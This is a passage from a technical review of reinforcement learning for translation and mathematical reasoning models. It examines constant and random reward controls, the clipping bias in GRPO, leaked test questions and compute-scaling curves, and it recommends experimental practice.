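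In the three-word example, giving C a reward of 2 and the others 1 makes the expected update favour C by 0.09. But 60% of draws still push A up by 0.4, and 90% of draws select a word other than C, so they provide no evidence that C is better.

The simulation treats each context separately, whereas a real model shares its weights between contexts, so learning that a word is right in one sentence can raise its probability in another. This sharing should help training, but the real translation run still fitted the prediction fairly well. The model already ranked the reference word first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the rest, the word ranked fourth or lower, and training moved few of those words. The main change was that more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second.

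A constant reward produced a similar change in ranks, also moving correct words from second place to first. The peakiness effect doesn't easily explain this, because sharpening a distribution without reordering it leaves the top word unchanged. One possible explanation is the stopping rule. The team ended training when BLEU on a development set had not improved for ten evaluations. Because BLEU is computed from reference translations, using it to decide when to stop can turn random changes to the weights into a slightly better model, even if the reward contributes nothing.

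They also observed that subtracting a constant to make the average reward zero stopped the translation model from learning, although centring the reward made learning faster in the simulations. BLEU-based rewards are never negative, so a run without a baseline combines a constant reward with a smaller part that varies with quality. Since learning stopped when the constant part was removed, that part was probably responsible for most of the learning.

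### A reply with more room to improve

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that models in the earlier tests had little left to learn from the reward. They trained German–English models in two settings, both with sentence BLEU as the reward. In the first, the model had already learned from IWSLT14, the same dataset of talks used for reinforcement learning. In the second, it had learned from WMT15, a different and much larger dataset, and had to adapt to the talks using rewards alone. They ran each reinforcement-learning experiment with three seeds.

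The scores below come from beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial translations at each step. The last column gives the change in the average probability of the word the model ranks most likely.

| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new domain | Favourite word's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 ± 0.01 | 20.35 ± 0.00 | +0.52 |
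| BLEU reward | 34.24 ± 0.04 | 22.62 ± 0.56 | +0.40 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled | 34.30 ± 0.10 | 23.50 ± 0.15 | +0.40 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 ± 0.03 | 24.53 ± 0.26 | +0.43 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 ± 0.05 | 27.08 ± 0.09 | +0.48 |

On familiar data, no method gained much more than half a point, but in the new domain the best method, minimum risk training, gained 6.7 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference translations reached 29.38, so minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of that method's gain without giving the model any references.

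The constant reward did not improve BLEU in the new domain, although it sharpened the distributions more than any other reward, so sharpening alone is not enough to raise BLEU. It also lowered the average probability of the reference word by 0.12, whereas the plain BLEU reward raised it by 0.10.

The 20.35 ± 0.00 is probably the score of the starting weights, kept by checkpoint selection. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores deteriorated with a constant reward at the learning rate they used for the other methods, and all three seeds match the starting model to two decimals on both the development and test sets. At a tenth of that learning rate, the constant reward gained 0.09 points on average. This result is the fairer control, and it leads to the same conclusion.

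Training the model on its own translations also exposes it to the new sentences without scoring its output. This did not help either: the model gained 0.1 points at the lower learning rate.

### Rewards that can go below zero

The BLEU reward alone added 2.3 points in the new domain, and allowing negative rewards roughly doubled that. Subtracting the running average of past rewards makes the reward negative for translations that score below that average, so the model can move away from them. It cannot do this when every reward lies between 0 and 1.

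Kiegeland and Kreutzer's rescaling maps each batch's lowest reward to −0.5 and its highest to 0.5. This also produces negative values, but it gained a point less. A likely reason is that it subtracts the midpoint of the range instead of the mean. If four translations score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.65, the mean is 0.25 and the midpoint is 0.35, so the rescaled rewards average −0.17 and the update discourages the sampled translations on balance. The batches were also small (256 tokens, or perhaps ten sentences), so one unusual translation could shift the whole scale. Taking the minimum and maximum over all earlier rewards made results worse.

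Minimum risk training compares several translations of the same sentence. It draws five, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one within the set, and raises the average reward under those rescaled probabilities Q. The gradient for a set is proportional to

Σ Q(yᵢ)·(rᵢ − r̄)·∇log π(yᵢ), with r̄ = Σ Q(yᵢ)·rᵢ.

The method compares each translation with the others in its set, much as GRPO does, so it adjusts for some sentences being harder to translate. It also used five translations per source sentence, while the other methods used one, and this accounts for some unknown part of its lead.

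Choshen and colleagues criticised minimum risk training because it does not maximise the expected reward. They proved this with a one-parameter example in which the best setting is 0.25 but the method settles near 0.295. The flaw reduces the expected reward only slightly in that example, from 0.5625 to 0.560.

Later work also found it important to compare translations of the same sentence. In *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) found that normalising rewards over a batch gave hard sentences mostly negative rewards and easy ones mostly positive rewards, almost regardless of how good each translation was for its sentence. Normalising rewards across the translations of each sentence was the most important part of their method, which gained about two BLEU points on average across nine tasks.

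### How far the two studies conflict

The reply counters the broad claim that rewards don't matter in translation. It doesn't establish where the 0.41 points in the 2019 study came from, because the two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer.

| | Choshen and colleagues | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, familiar data | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with a plain BLEU-based reward | 0.42 | 0.12 | 2.27 |
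| Gain with a constant reward | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 (0.09 at a lower learning rate) |
| Learning rate | 0.005, with warm-up and decay | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Reward | Average BLEU of 20 sampled completions, for each word | BLEU of the whole sentence | BLEU of the whole sentence |

In the middle column, which most closely matches the original experiment, the constant reward brought no gain, but it also barely changed the model. The probability of the model's most likely word rose by 0.02, compared with 0.20 under the BLEU reward. The nominal learning rate was 500 times lower than in 2019, so this run can hardly test whether strong sharpening raises BLEU on familiar data. The new-domain run did produce strong sharpening, but that model was often wrong, so raising the probability of its first choice would not be expected to help.

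To settle the matter, someone would have to rerun the 2019 configuration with several seeds and a fixed number of updates, changing one factor at a time. Choshen and colleagues describe their improvement as very stable across trials and starting models but give no standard deviation.

The effect of the reward baseline depends just as much on the configuration. Learning stopped when Choshen and colleagues centred the reward. A learned baseline changed the results of Wu and colleagues by at most 0.04 points, perhaps because their models' distributions were already so concentrated that the gradient had little variance to remove. Subtracting a running average improved Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results in both of their settings. But REINFORCE with a running average, one of the comparison methods Donato and colleagues used, averaged 25.8 over the nine tasks, compared with 25.9 for the starting models.

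Room for improvement explains some of this variety and also makes the Jerusalem group's follow-up harder to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) argued that the huge vocabulary was the main obstacle, since a model can learn a word's value only by trying it. When they cut the target vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000, reinforcement learning improved scores by an average of 1.2 BLEU on four language pairs, compared with 0.3 for the large vocabulary. It also moved more reference words up from low ranks.

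The small-vocabulary models, however, started 1.4 to 3.2 points lower and were still behind after training. On German–English they went from 21.83 to 23.23, while the large-vocabulary model went from 25.07 to 25.67. Some of the extra gain may have come from weaker models being easier to improve. The study's training combined a reward term with ordinary supervised learning, and as another kind of control, it tested each part alone on German–English. The combination did better than either part, so further supervised training does not account for the whole gain.

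### Learned quality metrics

Translation researchers have since moved from BLEU towards learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMETKiwi, which are models trained on human judgements of translations. As rewards, these metrics have all the weaknesses described in the previous section. A constant or random reward would be at least as informative a control for them as for BLEU, but none of the comparisons below includes one.

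Donato and colleagues considered a constant-reward control but left it out because their method subtracts the mean reward of a sentence's translations, so a constant reward makes every advantage zero. The same happens in minimum risk training and GRPO. A constant reward can therefore be used to test for the peakiness effect in plain REINFORCE, but not in the methods most teams now use.

The researchers instead trained models on different rewards and checked whether the results differed. On German–English talks, the starting model scored 30.1 BLEU. Training on BLEURT lowered this to 29.5 BLEU but gave a BLEURT score of 62.3, compared with 58.6 after training on BLEU. An artefact that did not depend on the reward could not explain this difference between the two models.

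Comparing informative rewards with one another does not show how much of their shared gain comes from the training procedure itself. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score to 32.1, and training on each of the four other rewards based on overlap with the reference, including one that only counts shared words, brought it to within 0.2 points of that. The results may be similar entirely because these rewards give high scores to the same translations, but any benefit from the training procedure would also be common to all of them.

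Recent work with large language models has the same gap. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using BLEU, COMETKiwi or both as the reward. For English to Chinese, the 3-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose from 15.9 to 33.7 with the BLEU reward and to 24.3 with the COMETKiwi reward. Its COMETKiwi score rose from 52.1 to 60.6 with the BLEU reward and to 69.8 with the COMETKiwi reward. Each reward raised its own metric most, but also raised the other by more than eight points.

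Some of that common gain may come from better formatting. The reward also required the model to put its reasoning and its translation between separate markers, and the starting model had no instruction training. In this setup, a constant quality score would be a meaningful control even under GRPO, because the format part of the reward would still vary. It would measure how much the model improves by learning to present a translation properly.

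The choice of metric can also affect which reward looks best. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared combinations of three rewards for Tibetan–Chinese translation under matched settings. Rewarding both similarity of meaning and answering in the right language gave a semantic similarity score of 0.716. Replacing the similarity reward with BLEU gave 0.638, and using all three rewards gave 0.618. The paper concludes that the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone. The results show that the choice of reward matters, but the models were compared on semantic similarity, which only some of them were trained to increase. The comparison also lacks an uninformative reward as a baseline.

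Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, avoid that problem by judging with chrF++, which measures overlap with reference translations and plays no part in their reward. They trained NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, using only source sentences and a reward that combined COMETKiwi with a score for similarity of meaning. Scores improved for all 13 target languages. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found with a new domain. The largest gain, 5.0 points, was for Traditional Chinese, which the starting model is known to confuse with Simplified Chinese.

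The two ablations varied the KL penalty and the amount of data. Randomly shuffling the same scores among the translations of each sentence would keep the mean and spread of the rewards, so GRPO would still update the model, but the scores would no longer track quality. Random rewards became a prominent control in work on mathematics, where some models improved a great deal when trained with them.

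## Random and incorrect rewards in mathematical reasoning

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how far reinforcement learning for mathematics depends on knowing which answers are right. In one run they gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, regardless of its content. After 300 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised for mathematics, scored 21.4 points higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers instead raised its score by 29.1 points.

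The team used GRPO with no KL penalty and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The trainer made eight updates from each batch of 64 problems, with 16 responses per problem. The starting model scored 49.4%, which understates its ability because the score depends heavily on the prompt.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 28.8 | 29.1 |
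| Majority | it matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a common but wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |

In the last two columns, the format reward is 6.4 points better than the random reward after 150 steps but 7.6 points worse after 300, so a study's ranking of the two would depend on when it stopped training. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for these results, so either order could be partly due to chance.

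Unlike a random reward, the incorrect reward depended on the model's answer. The team labelled each training problem with the starting model's most common answer and kept only the problems where that label was wrong. They suggest that many wrong labels were close to the right answer, so mostly sound reasoning could still earn the reward. A response also had to end in a readable answer to match any label, so the incorrect reward was partly a format reward. This run used a different selection of training problems from the others, so its gain is not strictly comparable with theirs.

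Most of the effect disappeared with other models. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, although several improved with correct ones. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Because the test has only 30 questions, the team thinks differences below about two points may be meaningless.

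### A habit of writing code

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so when rewards are random, the answers it penalises are right as often as the ones it rewards. Random rewards therefore don't help merely because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right. The advantage is zero on average and unrelated to the response, so without clipping, the expected update is zero, as it is for a constant reward in plain REINFORCE.

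Individual updates still change the model, and Shao and colleagues examined how. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and then predicted the program's output without running it. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in prose. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%.

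After 150 steps of random rewards, the model had switched from prose to code on 142 of the 500 test problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. This added 64 correct answers, out of a net gain of 78. On the 268 problems where it used code both times, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, so the model used code more often but did not get better at it. The switch to code does not explain the whole gain, because accuracy also rose from 45.5% to 93.9% on the 33 problems the model answered in prose both times. Less repetition may explain this rise, since the starting model often repeated itself and a reward for avoiding repetition also raised its score.

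The switch could still have been a by-product of the improvement, so the team changed the amount of code directly. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also produced gains. When the team rewarded correct formatting only in responses without that word, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But the same restriction did not reduce the incorrect reward's gain on MATH-500, so code cannot fully explain that gain.

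The habit of writing code also helps to explain why other models did not benefit. The Llama models wrote no code. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its prose answers. Strengthening the habit would probably not help that model.

### Whether clipping causes the gain

An expected update of zero does not explain why the model moved towards code and not away from it. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which PPO also uses. By the later updates on a batch, some token probabilities have changed since sampling. If a token's probability has risen above 1.2 times its old value, clipping removes the upward pushes from positive advantages but not the downward pushes from negative ones, so the average push is downwards. If the probability has fallen below 0.8 times its old value, the reverse holds and the average push is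 upwards.

Clipping favours tokens that were already likely. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with probability 0.02 crosses that limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the policy would then concentrate on what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

To test this, the team trained without clipping in three ways: removing it from the loss, enlarging the minibatch so that each batch gave only one update, or sampling fewer responses per batch, which also gave only one update. Clipping cannot affect the first update because no probability has changed yet. On average across seeds, the model improved with clipping but not meaningfully without it.

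The two versions with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so their accuracy may have stayed level because they trained less. Deleting clipping from the loss kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In the abstract of a February 2026 revision, they say they show the clipping bias and use it to explain the gain.

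*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with similar settings and disputes this explanation. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping reduced the policy's entropy, while training without it increased entropy. Accuracy could rise in both cases, so a gain did not require a more concentrated policy.

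They add that clipping affected at most 0.2% of cases, and calculate that the ordinary part of the training objective is about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs, because even a small correction can matter over a long training run. With random rewards, the ordinary part has a random sign and tends to cancel out over many updates, while clipping pushes in a consistent direction.

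The runs show that a model can gain from random rewards without clipping. It is unclear whether clipping makes such gains more frequent, because the two teams' averages point in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. That study attributes the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

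### Leaked test questions

If a model saw the test questions during pretraining, random rewards might raise its score just by bringing out answers it already remembers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by giving models only the beginning of each test question. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question word for word (the rest is about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power) and then gave the correct answer, 7.

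| Test, with the first 60% of each question given | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes it exactly | Llama3.1-8B completes it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. The model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. However, a leak alone does not explain a gain, because the starting model had seen the same questions and still scored only 49.4% in the original experiment.

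For a test without leaks, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and checked it on 300 others, once with five calculation steps per problem and once with ten. Many answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for an answer a close to the true value b:

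r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a small constant. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on the five-step problems, which the team attributes to learning the answer format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

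The team concludes that leaked questions, rather than mathematical skill, explain the original result. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because besides removing the leak it changed the training problems, the form of the correct reward, and the task itself, from competition mathematics to long decimal arithmetic. A habit that helps with word problems may be useless for evaluating a ten-step fraction. A closer test would use new competition problems, as AIME 2025 does, but many more of them.

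Wu and colleagues combine leaks and clipping in one explanation. They argue that memorised answers consist of very probable tokens, which clipping makes even more probable. If Chen and colleagues are right about clipping, the evidence of a leak still holds, but clipping does not explain how the leak led to the gain.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a follow-up from January 2026, searches the network for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That may be a reasonable way to find examples to study, but it assumes the explanation in question and so cannot confirm it.

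Chen and colleagues offer a counterexample from another family. They trained a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and averaged six runs for each model:

| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48% | 49 ± 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no clipping) | 64% | 70 ± 1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66% | 74 ± 3% |

The Llama result shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen. It does not rule out leaks, because by the team's own account both the Llama model's base and its teacher show signs of contamination with MATH-500. The smallest model is more informative. It belongs to the Qwen family and may have seen the questions too, yet it barely improved, which suggests that a leak is not enough. (The 7B model gained only 6 points here, against 21.4 in the original study, but ended at about 70% in both. Most of the difference is in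 the starting score.)

### The state of the starting model

Chen and colleagues think that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses' rewards exceed the group mean by a total of n(G − n)/G. The team defines damage as the amount of this total lost when rewards are random, and shows that it has a mean of n(G − n)/G and a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). For a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when 8 responses are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are.

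The formula explains why training fluctuates less when nearly all responses are correct. But it does not explain a gain, because on average the damage cancels the entire useful signal, for strong and weak models alike. The formula also gives the same values for 1 correct response in 16 as for 15 in 16, so it implies that a very weak model should train as smoothly as a very strong one.

A more direct test, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), separates the model that writes the responses from the model that learns from them. The team used two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining on general web text and one after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with selected and more task-focused data. Each copy wrote responses to computer-generated arithmetic word problems, and the team assigned random rewards to them. Both copies then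 trained on both sets of responses for 500 updates, in 16 paired runs. Within each set, the two learners received identical responses and rewards.

| Responses written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy | Mean gain of the other 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% | 0.2 |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.4 |
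| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% | 2.3 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% | 11.7 |

(The last column follows from the others.) The later copy gained more on average from either set, even though the same wrong answers had earned rewards by chance. The quality of the responses therefore cannot explain the difference between learners. Quality still seems to matter, since both learners gained more from the later copy's responses.

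Current accuracy is also a poor guide to what training can achieve. Two other OLMo checkpoints scored 3.5% on these problems, but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues call this a difference in reachability, the performance a model can reach with further training within a given budget. The term doesn't explain what causes the difference. Mid-training may have taught the later checkpoint to combine skills it already had, or just made this type of problem familiar.

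Another experiment removed the questions. The team trained a later mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2, which had an accuracy of 20.5%, on random tokens with random rewards. In one condition, the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a final line. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems. In the other condition, the prompt contained only random tokens, and every recorded score in 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no training question to remember or solve, so the instruction must have been enough to make it write something that training could strengthen.

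*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in answer checking, calls the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations also overlap, since a model can have a useful habit, have memorized some test questions and be at a stage where small changes bring out both. A decisive experiment would train the same models under one prompt, with and without clipping, and test every run on leaked and new competition problems.

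### The best run and the average run

The 80% result from the shared-response experiment is the most striking number in the paper and the least typical. That run accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points gained by the 16 runs in its row, so the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. In the bottom row, the best run reached only 57%, but the other 15 gained an average of 11.7 points. The earlier copy's responses were therefore better training material for the later copy when judged by the best run, but much worse when judged by the mean.

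Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward provides no information about the correct answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 runs brings that information back, because scoring the runs requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues therefore use the expected gain as their formal measure, although they emphasise the highest score in several plots.

With freshly sampled responses and random rewards, the later copy gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, which puts the average final accuracy at 40.3%. That average combines two very different groups of runs. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. The mean gain was also unstable across training stages, ranging from −11.8 to 26.8 points over twelve mid-training checkpoints and exceeding ten points at only three of them.

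When large gains are rare, counting them is a weak way to compare two conditions. If 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points in one condition and none of 32 did in the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing the absolute change in every run uses more of the data and may detect a difference that the count misses. But a significant result would mean that scores change more in one condition, possibly in both directions, not that the model improves more on average.

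### Running a random-reward control

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random and similar rewards as diagnostic controls and testing on several model families. The control run should use the same prompts, number of updates, amount of tuning and rule for choosing a checkpoint as the run with the real reward.

The method of drawing random rewards also affects how many groups produce an update. With a fair coin and groups of 16, practically every group contains both rewards and produces an update. With correct rewards, many groups on very easy or very hard problems produce none. Shuffling the real rewards within each group, the control suggested above for translation, removes this difference at the start of training. The difference may not matter much, though. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 with a probability of only 0.001, so about one group in 63 produced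 an update, and they still report an eventual gain of 15 to 20 points.

A majority-vote reward makes the comparison more informative. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, points out that the gap between correct and random rewards mixes the value of knowing the right answer with the value of making the model more consistent. A majority-vote reward needs no answer key, so it can separate the two. The total gain divides into

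(random − untrained) + (majority − random) + (correct − majority).

In the results of Shao and colleagues, the three parts are 15.6, 11.4 and 1.8 points after 150 steps, and 21.4, 5.7 and 2.0 points after 300 steps. Knowledge of the right answers added about two points beyond majority voting at both times, but even that gain is uncertain without a measure of variation between runs. The split would be different for a weaker model. In Gao's simulations, a majority-vote reward does harm when the model's most common answer is usually wrong, because training then reinforces the error. The simulations are less useful for explaining the gain from random rewards, which have practically no effect in them.

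Experiments need enough seeds to detect rare successes. If one run in 16 makes a large gain, an experiment with three seeds will miss it 82% of the time. Reports should include every final score as well as the mean. At the 192 processor-hours per run that Shao and colleagues needed, comparing two rewards on three model families with five seeds each would take 5,760 processor-hours. A smaller team could use smaller models, but the results might not carry over to larger ones, as the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models illustrate.

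The families should include one that does not usually respond to random rewards. OLMo is convenient because its training data are public, so a team can search them for the test questions. The test should use problems written or generated after the model's release. They should be similar in kind to the training problems, and there should be enough of them to detect the expected gain.

If the control improves the mean score as much as the real reward does, the team cannot attribute the gain to the information in its reward. The gain may come from a stronger habit, better formatting or recall, and testing the model on new problems helps distinguish these causes. The real reward may still have taught the model something, because two kinds of training can reach similar scores in different ways. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then less as its prose answers became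 more accurate, but with random rewards it kept relying on code.

If the real reward brings a gain and the control doesn't, the information in the real reward mattered for that model, task and training budget. That information may have been only about format, which training with a format reward can check. If the test questions leaked, a correct reward may instead have strengthened recall more than random rewards did. A control may also show no gain because training was too short. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to gain from random rewards only after 100 steps, so a control that stopped at 50 would have shown no gain.

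## Short training runs, small models and changes in the ranking of methods

Stopping early can hide a gain from a control reward, and it can also make the wrong training method look best. The cost of a run is roughly proportional to

updates × prompts per update × responses per prompt × tokens per response × model parameters.

A training run of 100 updates, with 64 prompts per update and 8 responses of 2,000 tokens per prompt, generates 51,200 responses, or about 102 million tokens. A team on a fixed budget can raise one of these factors only by lowering another.

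Each limit on training or model size can favour some methods over others. A run with few updates favours a method that improves quickly at first. Sampling few responses per prompt makes rare successes easy to miss. If the policy solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of 8 responses contains at least one correct response 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 73% of the time. A tight limit on response length cuts off long answers, which then usually count as wrong, so training favours short reasoning. A small model may lack abilities that a method would otherwise strengthen.

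The problem of rankings changing with training length is older than language models. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that standard game-playing experiments have ranged from 400,000 to 200 million frames, probably more because of cost than for scientific reasons. It cites a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues in which the ranking of algorithms depended strongly on the number of frames.

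### A curve for training compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in October 2025, summarises a training run with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute used, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and R(C) is the average score on held-out problems. R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, a run has made 75% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid.

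The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with checkable answers. Every 100 updates, the team measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, sampling 16 responses to each. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to accuracy over the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 1,000 updates. Accuracy rose quickly and almost linearly during this period, and less stable runs often levelled off early or strayed from the curve. For the longest run, including the early points did not change the estimated ceiling of 0.645. The small study described earlier used about 21 GPU-hours per run, so its runs would probably end long before the fitted part of the curve began, although the figures are only loosely comparable because the processors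 and models were different.

Early data also contain little information about the ceiling. When C is much smaller than C_mid and B = 1, the curve is close to R₀ + (A − R₀)·C/C_mid, which depends on A and C_mid only through the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid. A run with a possible gain (A − R₀) of 0.30 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours therefore starts out much like one with a possible gain of 0.15 and a midpoint of 500. After 50 GPU-hours, the two runs have gained 0.0143 and 0.0136, a difference far too small to detect with an ordinary test set.

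### How two curves cross

In this invented example, both methods start at R₀ = 0.30 and have B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 50,000 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

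Setting the two curves equal gives the crossing point:

C = (0.30 × 3,000 − 0.40 × 1,000)/(0.70 − 0.60) = 5,000.

A team that found X ahead of Y at 500 GPU-hours might extend both runs to 1,000 GPU-hours to check. X's lead would grow from 0.04 to 0.05, which would seem to confirm the result, but Y starts to catch up only after that point.

In the earlier example with a learned reward, the ranking reversed because of overoptimisation, as the faster method's score peaked and began to fall first. Here neither score falls, so the reversal would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward.

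The 2025 study found real crossings of this kind. Its final recipe, ScaleRL, normally allowed responses of about 14,000 tokens and used a batch size of 768. The team fitted these values:

| Setting | C_mid | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Responses of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch size 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
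| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer responses and larger batches both slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. Assuming R₀ is 0.30 for both response lengths, the standard setting leads by about 0.59 to 0.45 at 10,000 GPU-hours, and the curves cross near 35,000. Even with such long runs, where the curves cross is uncertain. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the team adopted a margin of 0.02. Lowering the ceiling for long responses by that much, from 0.645 to 0.625, would move the crossing to about 54,000 GPU-hours.

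### Changes to the ceiling and changes to the speed

The team first tested individual changes to a method resembling GRPO, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. One of these changes, calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates responses and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different token probabilities, and these differences affect the probability ratio that GRPO and PPO use. The 32-bit calculation made the differences smaller.

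The GSPO and CISPO losses both had much higher performance ceilings than the DAPO loss. GSPO uses one probability ratio for a whole response, while CISPO caps the weight a ratio gives to a token without removing that token's gradient. Changing how the loss averages over tokens mainly affected the speed of learning.

The team then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin, even with the DAPO loss or without the precision fix. The runs differed mostly in speed. For example, the exponent B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with the DAPO loss.

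A change can therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe and make almost no difference to a strong one. This matters for small studies, which often add a single component to plain GRPO. Some of the early ceiling estimates may also have been less accurate, because those runs were a quarter as long and the margin of 0.02 comes from the stable final recipe.

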